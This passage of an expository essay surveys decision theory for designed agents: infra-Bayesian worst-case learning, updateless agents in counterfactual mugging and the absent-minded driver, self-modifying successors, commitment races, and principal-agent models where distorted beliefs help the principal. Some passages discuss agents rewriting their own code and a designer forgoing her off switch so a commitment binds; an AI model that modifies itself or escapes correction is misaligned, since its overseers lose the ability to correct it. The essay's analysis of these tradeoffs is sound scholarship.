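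| *b* | Accepting after a match | Constant from the other branch | Total if it accepts | Total if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 | −1 |

The agent's worst total is 0.5 if it accepts and −1 if it refuses, so it accepts. The prior on which the second coin always lands tails no longer leads it to refuse, because under that prior the agent would have won the bet after a mismatch.

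But the constant depends on what the agent would have done in the other branch. If the agent would have refused there, the constant is 0. Accepting after a match then has a worst case of −1 and refusing has a worst case of 0, so the agent refuses. Refusing in both branches is therefore stable even though accepting in both is better, and the update leads to the best plan only if the agent has already found that plan. Kosoy points out that the update depends on the agent's utility function and on its policy in the other branches. Hanany and Klibanoff's rule has much the same drawback.

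### Environments that predict the agent

The same approach can handle Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has guessed whether you will take one box or both. Kosoy's agent treats the prediction as completely unknown, so its hypothesis allows either one. It also assumes that it would receive infinite utility if the prediction were wrong.

| | Predictor expects one box | Predictor expects both |
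|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | Infinite utility |
| Agent takes both | Infinite utility | $1,000 |

The worst case is $1,000,000 if the agent takes one box and $1,000 if it takes both, so it takes one. If the predictor is always right, the agent will never see evidence against the bizarre-looking assumption that a failed prediction brings infinite reward. For an agent that plans for the worst case, giving an outcome infinite utility has the same effect as ruling it out. This closely resembles the agent-referential reading of "the predictor will foresee your policy," which also rules out false predictions. In a later version of the theory, Kosoy and Appel represent a failed prediction as an impossible event, with an empty set of distributions. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, so they no longer need to assume the infinite reward separately.

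The method fails when the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a situation that never arises. In one variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large one only if it expects the agent to leave the thousand dollars behind on seeing the million. Suppose the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both. It leaves the large box empty, so the agent never gets the chance to prove it wrong and never receives the infinite utility. The agent's worst case is therefore the same whatever it would have done on seeing the million.

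The method works again if the large box is sometimes full by accident. Even a 1% chance of exposing a false prediction has infinite expected utility, so the worst case is again a correct prediction. Kosoy suggests that the agent could create this chance itself by occasionally acting at random, but she finds this "a little hacky" and thinks it may be fair to exclude such problems. The remaining problems include counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor rewards people who would have paid it had a coin landed the other way. Kosoy says an agent that faces one of these problems repeatedly will converge to the payoff of the best policy chosen in advance, provided that its prior includes the right hypothesis.

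### What such agents can learn

When Kosoy spoke to Filan, she and Appel had proved bounds on learning only for toy settings. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) covers a broader class of problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms. In the standard version, each arm has a fixed probability distribution over results, which the agent has to learn. In Kosoy's version, each arm has a set of distributions, and an opponent may pick any of them in each round. Kosoy gives an algorithm, IUCB, and proves an upper bound on its total regret, with a separate bound for problems with a gap between the best arm and the rest. She also proves lower bounds on regret in particular cases.

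*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends this work to tasks with a series of states. In one class of models in the paper, each hypothesis includes one recommended action for each state and makes no prediction about the other actions. For the recommended action, the hypothesis sets a minimum for the sum of the expected reward and a score for the next state. So a hypothesis can be true and useful while describing very little of the world.

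These guarantees still depend on substantial assumptions. The designer must give the agent a class of hypotheses, at least one of which contains the truth. This is weaker than requiring one exact distribution to be true. The bandit algorithm also relies on a linear structure in the problem. For longer tasks, Kosoy told Filan that guarantees of this kind usually assume that the agent can't make an irreversible mistake. The bounds cover how much the agent loses while learning but not how much computation it needs, which *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) addresses.

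Regret here means the shortfall from the best payoff the agent could have guaranteed, rather than from the payoff of the best policy for the actual world. Suppose the agent's only true hypothesis is that arm A pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.45, and arm B with a probability between 0.2 and 0.9. An agent that always picks A has no regret by this standard, even if B would have paid 90% of the time. If the agent's class also contains the true hypothesis that B pays at least 80% of the time, the regret guarantee applies to that hypothesis too, so the agent must learn to pick B.

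### Are worst-case agents too cautious?

Experiments suggest that caution can indeed hurt an agent's performance. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* compares infra-Bayesian and Bayesian agents on bandit problems where one arm may be a trap. The two behaved almost identically when most worlds were risky and the Bayesian's prior reflected this. The Bayesian did worse when its prior was wrong, and sampling from its posterior to choose arms helped only slightly. But in a fairly safe setting, the infra-Bayesian agent had substantially higher regret, measured here against the best policy for the true world. So the experiments support using the infra-Bayesian agent only if the designer has reason to fear traps that her prior would understate.

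In their 2011 paper, Grünwald and Halpern reply that maximin is less pessimistic than people often think. Its solution is often the same as that of a Bayesian whose prior is as spread out as possible, and in the original Monty Hall problem its solution is the standard one, to switch. The coin bet supports their view, since an agent following the plan with the best guarantee accepts the bet. The excessive caution in that example comes from looking for a new worst case after each observation.

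A designer could also have the agent minimize its largest regret instead of maximizing its worst payoff, but this doesn't solve the updating problem. In the coin bet, the policy with the smallest maximum regret is again always to accept. If the agent updates every prior first, however, accepting could leave it 2 worse off than refusing, and refusing could leave it 3 worse off than accepting. It then minimizes its largest regret by accepting only 60% of the time, which makes the regret 1.2 either way. Its expected payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

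Infra-Bayesianism is another way to limit caution, because the agent takes the worst case only within each hypothesis and weights the hypotheses by its prior. The robot whose maze may be sealed has no reason to walk if a single hypothesis covers both open and sealed mazes. If the designer instead makes them separate hypotheses, with prior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a policy that solves every open maze is worth 0.9 and standing still is worth 0. The sealed mazes no longer affect the choice, because every policy gets the same reward in them. The agent's caution therefore depends on how the designer divides her uncertainty into hypotheses, which she can do only where she is willing to state probabilities.

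## Agents that keep to the plan made before the evidence

Even a designer who has one prior, can write it down, and wants only to maximize expected utility can do better with an agent that doesn't update. This happens when the agent's payoff after one observation depends on what it would have done after another. The best plan may then include an action that looks like a mistake once the agent has seen the evidence.

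### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) gave what became the standard example. Omega, a predictor known to be honest and accurate, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Omega now tells you all this for the first time, adds that the coin landed tails, and asks for the money. You will never meet Omega again.

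Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. But an agent that has updated on tails compares losing $100 with losing nothing, so it refuses. Omega can foresee this refusal, so it would have given the agent nothing on heads either.

The proof that planning and updating agree fails here because the expected utility of a policy π is now

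$$\tfrac12\,U(\pi(\text{tails}),\text{tails})+\tfrac12\,U(\pi(\text{tails}),\text{heads})$$

The action planned for tails appears in both terms, so the designer can't maximise them separately. An agent that updates on tails considers only the left-hand term. This case violates the condition that nobody reacts to how the agent responds to evidence.

Evidential decision theory recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but it doesn't recommend paying Omega here. Once you know that the coin landed tails, paying is no longer evidence that you will receive any money. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, causal and evidential agents both refuse to pay, though both would see the value of agreeing if asked beforehand.

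Omega doesn't have to be a perfect predictor. If it is right with probability *r*, paying is worth 5,000*r* − 50 and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − *r*), so paying is better whenever *r* is above 0.505.

A commenter on Nesov's post gives a more everyday version. Two lottery tickets are left, one of them wins $10,000, and each costs $100. While you are out, your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Many people would say you owe him $100, but other commenters point out that you have to go on living next to Bob. The first commenter also doesn't specify whether Bob would have kept the prize if he had expected you not to repay him.

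Deterrence has the same structure. Suppose a theft from a warehouse costs its owner 100, and having a security robot chase the thief costs another 10 and never recovers the goods. After a theft, a robot that updates and maximises expected utility won't chase the thief. A thief who knows this will rob the warehouse. If thieves know the robot would chase them anyway, they stay away and the owner loses nothing. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) makes this point about mutually assured destruction, a threat that causal and evidential agents can't credibly make if retaliation is costly.

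### The driver who can't remember

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) raised a similar problem without a predictor in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. A man is driving home along a motorway with two exits that look the same. When he reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1.

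If he drives on with probability *p* at each exit, his expected payoff is

$$4p(1-p)+p^2=4p-3p^2$$

This is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Always driving on earns 1, and always leaving earns 0.

The driver runs into trouble when he reconsiders at an exit. Suppose he had planned always to drive on. He is then equally likely to be at either exit, so leaving seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, twice what his plan would earn. But if he would reason this way at every exit, he would have left at the first one, so he must be there now and should drive on. *Paradox of the absentminded driver* quotes a passage in which Piccione and Rubinstein themselves call this reasoning circular.

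The best plan can run into trouble too. With *p* = 2/3, he reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two thirds of them, so he might reasonably give probability 3/5 to being at the first. Suppose he now picks a new probability *q* of driving on, for this exit and any later one. His expected payoff seems to be

$$\tfrac35(4q-3q^2)+\tfrac25(4-3q)=1.6+1.2q-1.8q^2$$

which is highest at *q* = 1/3. A driver who really used 1/3 at both exits would earn only 1 on average. If he kept revising his plan in this way, he would eventually settle at *q* = 4/9, which earns about 1.19.

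Aumann, Hart and Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the driver faces different considerations when planning and when acting, but that there is no inconsistency. In their analysis, the driver controls only what he does at his current exit, and should take it as given that he drives on with probability 2/3 at the other. He assigns probability 3/5 to being at the first exit and 2/5 to being at the second, so leaving now is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Driving on is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2 at the first exit and 1 at the second, so its expected value is 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6 as well. He is therefore indifferent and has no reason to abandon his plan. No other probability leaves him indifferent, so 2/3 is the only ratifiable plan.

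The dispute is about what the driver may treat as fixed. Aumann and his colleagues hold the other choice fixed while the driver considers this one, as in the strategy-referential reading of claims about a policy. In the revision to 1/3, the driver changes both choices at once but keeps a belief about where he is that came from the old plan. That combination is hard to defend, because a driver who used 1/3 at both exits would have a 3/4 chance of being at the first.

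In this case, the memory condition fails. The driver can see the same thing twice on one trip and can't tell the two occasions apart, so one rule has to cover both. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* explains that his two decisions are correlated only because his memory is imperfect. Seeing an exit also gives him nothing to update on in the usual way, since every possible trip includes the first exit.

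### Updateless policies

An updateless agent avoids these problems because it keeps to the policy that is best according to its prior. In the formal definition in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011), the agent computes the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs, chooses the best mapping *f*\*, and returns *f*\*(*X*) when it receives input *X*.

Dai (2009) proposed the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He imagines an agent as a program that knows its own code and works out what would happen, in every world it cares about, if it gave a certain output for a certain input. It never sets the probability of a world to zero and rescales the rest. If its output makes no difference in some world, that world doesn't affect its choice.

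Such an agent can still learn from evidence. In Dai's example, it watches someone draw balls from an urn that starts with five red and five white ones. Before each draw, it states a probability that the ball will be red, and its payoff is a logarithmic score. The best policy is to state the proportion of red balls among those left in the urn. After one red ball is drawn, the agent states 4/9, as a Bayesian would.

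Dai's original version chose one response at a time. He changed this in 2010 because of cases like one that Demski and his colleagues describe, in which an agent chooses a red or a green button. Someone then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is its second turn, and has it choose again. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and otherwise nothing. If the agent thinks its other choice is red with probability *r*, green is worth 10(1 − *r*) and red is worth 5*r*, so it presses red whenever *r* is above 2/3. An agent that is confident it will press red on both turns can therefore do exactly that, and it gets $5 instead of $10. Dai's later version compares whole policies, so it picks green both times.

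The analysis by Aumann and his colleagues has the same limitation when applied to the buttons. An agent that holds the other choice fixed has no reason to leave the best plan, but it may also have no reason to leave a worse one.

### The designer's argument

The case for building an updateless agent needs only a few premises:

1. The designer chooses how the agent will behave before the evidence arrives.
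2. She ranks policies by their expected utility under her prior.
3. The payoff after one observation depends partly on what the agent would do after another, because somebody predicts the agent or because the agent forgets.
4. As a result, the best policy under her prior sometimes requires an action that is not best by the posterior.
5. An agent that updates and then maximises expected utility would not take that action.

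She should therefore build an agent that follows the policy anyway. A comment under Dai's post gives nearly the same rule from the agent's point of view, which is that it should do what its creator would want it to do. The agent imagines that its creator had time to write a table with the best output for every input, and returns the entry for the input it received.

The commenter wanted a rule that would also cover a harder case, in which two people each design an AI system and the two systems play one round of the prisoner's dilemma without seeing each other's code. A designer who would defect in that game herself wants her system to defect in it and also to pay Omega. A system that follows the rule does both.

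Few people would dispute the premises about the designer, but the third premise is more open to doubt because it depends on who the agent will meet. One commenter on Nesov's post invented Nomega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent meets Nomega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise, a payer expects $4,950(1 − *p*) and a refuser expects $10,000*p*. The designer should build a payer only if *p* is below about 0.33. Defenders of paying reply that nobody has more reason to expect Nomega than another predictor who punishes refusers. That seems right for invented beings, but a designer has to consider real ones. For example, a robot known never to yield to threats may deter criminals but also alarm the police.

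The designer will probably update too. When the coin lands tails and her agent is about to pay her $100, she will want to stop it. If she has kept an off switch and would use it, an accurate predictor will foresee that the agent won't pay, and will give it nothing on heads. So the plan has to bind her as well as the agent. This is a serious drawback if she wants to be able to correct her agent's mistakes, because she would have to give up that control in exactly the cases where its behaviour looks wrong.

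### Whether paying is rational

The designer's argument is about which agent to build. It doesn't show that paying Omega is rational once the coin has landed tails. Someone who thinks paying is irrational can accept the whole argument and say that it can be rational to build an agent that will act irrationally.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz agrees that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes usually end up richer, but he still thinks the rational choice is to take both. Functional decision theory measures the rationality of a pattern of behaviour by how well it serves the agent who has it, and Schwarz doesn't accept that measure.

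*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests a compromise in which paying is a way of cooperating with your past self, like keeping a promise, and the reason to pay comes from outside decision theory. The recommendations stay the same, so a designer doesn't need to choose between this view and the others.

Decision theorists also distinguish two ways to be consistent over time. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will want later and makes only plans it will carry out. It never plans to pay Omega, so it never breaks a plan. A resolute agent makes the best plan and sticks to it, so it pays. Both agents are consistent, so consistency alone is not a reason to pay. In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024), Dai says the sophisticated agent is still defective, because it would turn itself into an agent that pays if it could rewrite itself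 before the toss.

### Agents that would rewrite themselves

This defect matters to a designer because her agent may be able to change its own code or build a successor. Under the usual conditions, a Bayesian agent would leave decisions to its better-informed future self. But before the toss in counterfactual mugging, it would give up any amount less than $4,950 to make that future self pay.

Nesov mentions a simple way to commit to paying, which is to sign a contract that costs you $1,000 if Omega asks for $100 and you refuse. If the coin lands tails, paying is then cheaper than refusing, even for an agent that updates. The contract costs nothing if you keep to it, but you have to know about the deal before the coin lands. A designer who builds an updateless agent gets the same result for deals that neither she nor the agent foresaw.

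Demski and colleagues study when an agent would have no wish to change its successor. In their terms, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify it, given the chance. The agents may be the same system at different times, or a designer and the system she builds. They prove that an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself. The argument goes roughly as follows:

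1. Take any policy that involves self-modification, such as a robot rewiring its own circuits.
2. Some other policy produces the same outward behaviour without it. The robot only pretends to use the soldering iron, and then acts as the rewired robot would have acted.
3. By assumption, payoffs depend only on outward behaviour, so the two policies are equally good.
4. The self-modifying policy therefore can't be strictly better than every alternative.

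The assumption in the third step rules out environments that reward agents for how they think, such as one that rewards only agents that update. Demski and his colleagues are also dissatisfied with the result because an agent that has worked out every future action in advance has no need to trust anyone, and no realistic agent can plan that completely.

They therefore prove a version for agents that choose one response at a time. The agent doesn't need to know what it will do later, only that it will follow the same decision rule. But it must either estimate the value of its later choices as accurately as if it already knew them, or overestimate that value. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The theorem also allows each self-modification to change only one response, and it assumes there are no coordination failures like the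 one with the buttons. So it is far from a guarantee for a system that someone might build.

### What the agent should still learn from

An updating agent can have a reason to avoid information that an updateless agent lacks. Suppose Omega lets an agent choose whether to commit before it sees the coin. An updating agent would agree to pay and expect $4,950. If it saw the coin first, it would expect nothing, so it would give up almost $4,950 to remain ignorant. An updateless agent loses nothing by looking. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose early work on decision theory prompted Dai's, argued in a reply to Soto that an updateless agent never needs to avoid news because it reacts as its past self would have wanted.

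It does have to decide which information to act on. Demski and his colleagues illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely. Omega will ask for $10 on tails and pay $100 on heads. Before the real toss, it lets you watch some practice tosses. Suppose all ten land tails, which raises the probability of tails to 11/12. There are two versions of what Omega does next:

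- If Omega considers only what you would do after seeing those same ten tosses, a policy of paying in this situation is worth about −$0.83, so you should refuse.
- If Omega averages over all the practice tosses you might have seen, you should pay whatever you saw. Paying after ten tails makes the $100 more likely in all the other cases, where heads is a better prospect.

The best policy therefore uses exactly the evidence that Omega holds fixed when it asks what you would have done. *Doubts about Updatelessness* extends Good's theorem to show that such evidence never lowers the value of the best policy, so the agent should update on all of it and then choose a policy for the remaining evidence. In the paper's example, Omega pays you $2 on a good outcome if you would pay $1 on a bad one, and a signal changes the probability of the good outcome from 50% to either 75% or 25%. Paying only after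 a favourable signal is worth $0.625, compared with $0.50 for paying regardless of the signal.

A designer can also build an agent that is updateless about some facts and not others. If the agent may learn three facts, there are eight sets of facts it could ignore, from none to all three. Soto explores such mixtures in *The lattice of partial updatelessness*, but a designer can't choose among them from their structure alone, because the choice depends on who will predict her agent and what they will hold fixed.

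### Whose prior, and how early

Cole Wyeth raises a different objection in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*. He sees Bayesian reasoning as a demand that an agent's beliefs be consistent with each other and over time. Updateless theories extend this demand by requiring later actions to fit the agent's earliest beliefs. In that sense, they are an extreme form of Bayesianism rather than a rival to it. An updateless agent still maximises expected utility under its prior.

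Wyeth thinks this goes too far. An ordinary Bayesian with a poor prior can often recover as evidence comes in, but an updateless agent keeps using the poor prior to weigh its options. It is also unclear which prior the agent should use. Some defenders want it to honour every commitment it would have made at the earliest possible moment, even before it existed, when it would have known nothing about the universe. Their reason is that someone might have been predicting the agent while deciding whether to create it.

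The designer's argument offers a better answer to this than a general theory of rationality does, because the relevant prior is the designer's own when she builds the agent. If she already knows that Omega's coin landed tails, then paying is worth −$100 by her own beliefs, and she should build an agent that refuses. Her premises don't require her to honour bets that she already knows are lost. But she has to write her beliefs into the agent, and if she can't do that accurately, an updateless agent will keep her mistakes in cases where an updating one might correct them.

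Even a good prior may leave out possibilities nobody had thought of. *Open-minded updatelessness* tries to extend the approach to agents that become aware of new possibilities over time. It describes two versions and favors the one that is optimal in advance, but notes that other agents can sometimes exploit it.

### Being wrong about mathematics

Omega could use a mathematical fact instead of a coin, such as whether the trillionth digit of pi is even. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit may give each answer a probability of ½, and with those probabilities a policy of paying is again worth $4,950. If the agent is updateless about mathematics too, it should pay even after it has calculated the digit and found that it lost.

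A poor prior is a much worse problem for an agent that keeps to its early plan. Demski and his colleagues point out that an agent that has only begun to think can believe almost anything about mathematics, so the plans it then judges best may be close to arbitrary. Wyeth writes that he would not build a robot that way, because it could follow a stupid strategy forever after being wrong once about a calculation.

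A commenter on Soto's post suggests building an agent that is updateless about observations, such as coin flips, but always uses the results of its calculations. This agent would lose money to an Omega that bets on digits of pi, but the commenter thinks that loss is worth accepting. Soto doubts that anyone can cleanly separate the two kinds of information, and he expects that other agents may exploit the difference.

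*Doubts about Updatelessness* questions whether the bet on pi makes sense. To find out what the agent would do if the digit were different, Omega has to imagine the agent's calculations giving a false result. An agent that calculates the digit in several ways might notice the discrepancy, and Omega would then have to falsify more and more of the agent's mathematics. Two agents with the same behaviour could also get different rewards, just because one does its arithmetic in a form that is easier for Omega to tamper with. This would violate the fairness assumption that the theorems about self-modification rely on.

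Demski and his colleagues want an agent that acts as if it had updated on its calculations unless it has a good reason not to. They don't yet know how to build one. A designer who doesn't expect anyone to bet on digits of pi can reasonably let her agent update on all its mathematics.

Wyeth prefers an agent that starts out updating and makes commitments as it goes, using everything it knows at the time. It could handle any prediction problem it foresaw, and it would do some mathematics before deciding to change itself. He admits that it might still rewrite itself too early, and he thinks it is unsafe to give a new agent the tools for this unless someone can undo the changes and restart it.

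### Two agents that commit first

The designer's argument treats everyone else as responding to her agent's policy. That can't be true for both sides if two designers reason this way. Suppose two agents drive towards each other, with these payoffs for each:

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Agent swerves | 0 | −1 |
| Agent goes straight | 1 | −10 |

If the other driver will predict the agent's policy and respond sensibly, the best policy is to go straight whatever happens. More generally, going straight has the higher expected payoff if the other driver swerves with probability above 0.9. Two agents that each start out 95% sure that the other will give way will both commit to going straight, and each will lose 10. An agent that updated on seeing the other's commitment would swerve and lose only 1. But if others know that it will swerve, they have a reason to commit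 to going straight.

Soto argues that no rule can settle how far an agent should let its actions depend on what it learns about others. In a game of Chicken, responding to the other driver helps an agent avoid crashes but makes it easier to exploit, and which risk is greater depends on the agent's prior. Agents with different priors may make incompatible commitments. Even thinking about the other driver can be a disadvantage, because an agent that works out that its opponent won't yield may then conclude that it has to.

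One commenter suggests that an agent should punish bullies just enough to make bullying unprofitable. With these payoffs, the agent would go straight slightly more than one time in eleven against a driver who has committed to going straight, so the bully would expect less than the 0 that both get from swerving. Against someone who bullies it anyway, the agent would lose about 1.8 on average, compared with 1 if it always swerved. Soto replies that the other side may have a different idea of what is fair, and may have committed itself to punishing agents that resist.

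Agents can also make themselves hard to predict, for example by basing a choice on a random number, but a commitment affects what others do only if they can foresee it. So a designer who wants the benefits of an updateless agent has to let others predict how it will behave. If she kept its code secret, the agent would pay Omega on tails and collect nothing on heads.

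## When a principal gains from an agent with distorted beliefs

The agents in the earlier sections mostly wanted what their designers wanted. In a principal-agent model, a principal delegates a decision to an agent that has, or can get, information she lacks, but whose payoffs differ from hers. She usually tries to improve the result with a contract, such as one that pays a bonus. Some economists have asked what she would do if she could also choose the agent's beliefs, as a designer can, or as an employer can by choosing among applicants.

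An agent's distorted beliefs can help the principal by offsetting another fault in the agent, such as a reluctance to act, even if nobody else knows about the distortion. They can also help by changing how other people treat the agent, but only if those people can foresee how it will respond to evidence.

### Overconfidence as a cure for reluctance

Suppose the right action is an unknown number θ, normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The agent sees a signal *s*, which is θ plus normal noise with variance 1. The principal's loss is the squared distance between the agent's action and θ. The agent's loss is the same plus 0.5 times the square of its action, perhaps because large adjustments take effort.

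A Bayesian agent gives the signal a weight of 0.5, so it estimates θ as 0.5*s*. If its estimate is *m*, it minimises (*x* − *m*)² + 0.5*x*² by choosing *x* = 2*m*/3. It therefore chooses *s*/3, although the principal would prefer *s*/2. Her expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\tfrac{s}{3}-\theta\right)^2\right]=\tfrac{2}{9}-\tfrac{2}{3}+1\approx0.556$$

With *s*/2 it would be 0.5, the lowest achievable with this signal. If the agent gives the signal a weight of 0.75, as if the noise had a variance of only 1/3, its estimate is 0.75*s*. Its reluctance then reduces the action to 0.5*s*, so the two faults cancel exactly.

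Economists call this exaggerated faith in one's own information overprecision. Espitia (2026), in *Confidence and Organizations*, works out when an employer should want it in an employee. In his model, the two agree on how often each state and each signal occurs, and disagree only about how strongly a signal indicates a state. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the action taken and the action they prefer in that state. Their preferred actions differ, and the conflict of interest in a state is the employee's preferred action minus the employer's.

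In this model, the employee's beliefs affect how strongly he responds to what he sees, but not his average action. The employer therefore wants his action to differ by the same amount after every signal from the one she would have chosen with the same information. A well-calibrated employee is best only if the expected conflict doesn't depend on the signal. If the conflict falls as his preferred action rises, he responds too weakly, and she wants him to be overconfident. If it rises, she wants him to be underconfident. With more than two states or signals, Espitia proves the last two results only when the expected conflict doesn't vary too much.

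He also gives a formula for a signal that equals the state with probability ρ and is otherwise pure noise. If *y* is the employee's preferred action and *c* is the conflict, the best weight for the employee to give the signal is

$$\rho\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(y,c)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}\right)$$

as long as this is between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.5, *y* = 2θ/3 and *c* = −θ/3, the weight is again 0.75.

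Espitia's example of useful overconfidence is a manager who is reluctant to give a subordinate a low reward. His example of useful underconfidence is a risk manager at a nuclear power plant, who agrees with the director about what to do when danger is high but sees little need for precautions when it is low. For example, suppose the director wants a safety level of 4 in calm conditions and 10 in dangerous ones, while the manager wants 0 and 10. The two conditions are equally likely, and the manager's instruments are right 80% of the time.

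| | After a calm reading | After a warning | Director's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director's own choice | 5.2 | 8.8 | 5.76 |
| Well-calibrated manager | 2.0 | 8.0 | 11.20 |
| Manager who thinks the instruments are right 68% of the time | 3.2 | 6.8 | 9.76 |

The underconfident manager is better for the director on average, but after a warning he takes fewer precautions than the well-calibrated manager, who already takes too few. The director accepts this only because her squared loss counts a given shortfall in precautions the same in dangerous conditions as in calm ones. The director of a real plant would probably consider the shortfall worse in dangerous conditions, and might then prefer the well-calibrated manager.

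### Agents that stop learning too soon

An agent may also want the right decision but be unwilling to do enough research, because the burden of research falls on the agent and not the principal. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) shows that the principal can then gain from an agent whose prior differs from her own. Such an agent has a distorted prior but still updates by Bayes' rule.

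In their simplest example, a president appoints a minister to choose between two policies. The minister can pay to find out which is better. Suppose the president believes policy R is better with probability 0.8, a correct choice is worth 1, and finding out costs 0.3. A minister who shares her prior would gain only 0.2 from finding out, so he chooses R without checking. A minister who thinks the policies are equally likely to be better would gain 0.5, so he finds out and always chooses correctly.

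Here the most uncertain minister is best, but Ilinov and colleagues' full model leads to a more moderate conclusion. The agent can choose what kind of evidence to collect, and loses utility in proportion to how much it expects the evidence to reduce its uncertainty, measured by entropy. Under this assumption, agents with different priors stop at the same level of confidence. In the next example, that level is 90%, and the president's prior for R is still 0.8.

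| Minister's prior for R | Correct when R is better | Correct when L is better | Correct overall, by the president's prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 98.4% | 56.3% | 90.0% |
| 0.67 | 95.6% | 78.8% | 92.3% |
| 0.50 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

The minister with an even prior does more research than the one who shares the president's views, but he also chooses L too often in her view, and the two effects cancel. She does best with a minister who leans the same way as she does but is less certain. This result holds even if the minister only makes a recommendation and she decides, but it depends on her not caring about the cost of his research. If she cared about it as much as he did, she would want a minister who shared her prior.

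An agent may also have the right prior but misjudge its evidence. *Imposing commitment to rein in overconfidence in learning* (Fernandez, Mayskaya and Nikandrova, 2024) studies an agent that has to guess which of two equally likely states is true. The agent watches a noisy stream of evidence, and each unit of time it spends watching lowers its payoff, while the principal cares only about whether the guess is right. An overconfident agent overestimates the precision of the evidence and never discovers its mistake. The principal can require the agent to decide in advance how long to watch, or let it stop whenever it likes.

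An overconfident agent overestimates how much each extra minute of research will teach it, which encourages it to continue. It also overestimates how much it has already learned, which encourages it to stop. If it can stop at any time, it also stops sooner than it planned because it mistakes noise for strong evidence.

Their formulas give these chances of a correct guess when a unit of time costs as much as a correct guess is worth:

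| Agent | Fixes the length in advance | Stops when it likes |
|---|---|---|
| Judges the evidence correctly | 57.8% | 62.0% |
| Thinks the evidence is 8.3 times as precise as it is | 63.6% | 57.4% |

The factor of 8.3 is the best level of overconfidence at this cost for an agent that fixes the length in advance. If the same agent can stop when it likes, it stops when it thinks it is 92% likely to be right, but it is right only 57% of the time.

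The principal should therefore choose the overconfident agent here, but only if she can hold it to a fixed length of research. If research costs a fifth as much, a well-calibrated agent that stops when it likes is right about 87% of the time, while the best overconfident agent with a fixed length of research is right only 78% of the time. Fernandez and colleagues prove that, when the states are equally likely, an overconfident agent is worth choosing only if it commits in advance to how long it will research and learning is costly enough. If one state is more likely than the other, an overconfident agent may be best even without that commitment. But when learning is very costly, the principal may prefer not to hire an agent at all.

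### When a mistake makes effort cheaper

An agent with a wrong causal model may also need less pay. Schumacher and Thysen (2022), in *Equilibrium contracts and boundedly rational expectations*, give the example of a marketer whose unsolicited calls inform potential customers about the product but damage the firm's reputation. The marketer overlooks the damage.

Suppose the firm reaches its sales target with probability 0.6 if its marketer calls and 0.5 if she doesn't. She knows from experience that the probability is 0.6 when she calls, but she thinks it would fall to 0.4 if she stopped, because she doesn't realise that the firm's reputation would recover. If calling takes effort that she values at 1, a marketer with correct beliefs needs a bonus of 10 for reaching the target, since 0.1 × 10 = 1. This marketer needs only 5, since she believes calling raises the probability by 0.2. If the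 firm can't pay negative wages, its expected bonus payment falls from 6 to 3.

She is right about what she will earn by calling, so the deal is no worse than she thinks, and she won't discover her mistake as long as she keeps calling. Schumacher and Thysen show that this holds for a broad class of wrong models. But a mistake can also make an agent harder to motivate, so a principal who wants to profit from a false belief has to choose it carefully. Li and Oikonomou (2024), in *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs*, find that even a slightly wrong model can greatly reduce the most a principal can earn. They also give an example with three actions in which the agent's behaviour never settles down.

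### The judge who is hard to convince

In the cases so far, the agent's beliefs help by changing what the agent does. They can also change the evidence it receives. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) uses an example from Kamenica and Gentzkow in which a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible and designs the investigation that a judge will rely on. He can't lie about the results, but he can choose which tests to run.

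Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. With no evidence, she would acquit everyone and be right 70% of the time. The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones. The incriminated defendants make up 60% of the total, and half of them are guilty. A Bayesian judge has a posterior of exactly 0.5 for these defendants, so she convicts them. She acquits the other 40%, who are all innocent. She is right 70% of the time, the same as with no evidence.

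Now suppose the judge moves only a third of the way from her prior to the Bayesian posterior. To get her from 0.3 to 0.5, the prosecutor has to produce evidence that would take a Bayesian to 0.9. He can incriminate only one innocent defendant for every nine guilty ones, and she is right 96.7% of the time. Other degrees of stubbornness give these results:

| Share of the way the judge moves | Bayesian posterior needed to convict | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
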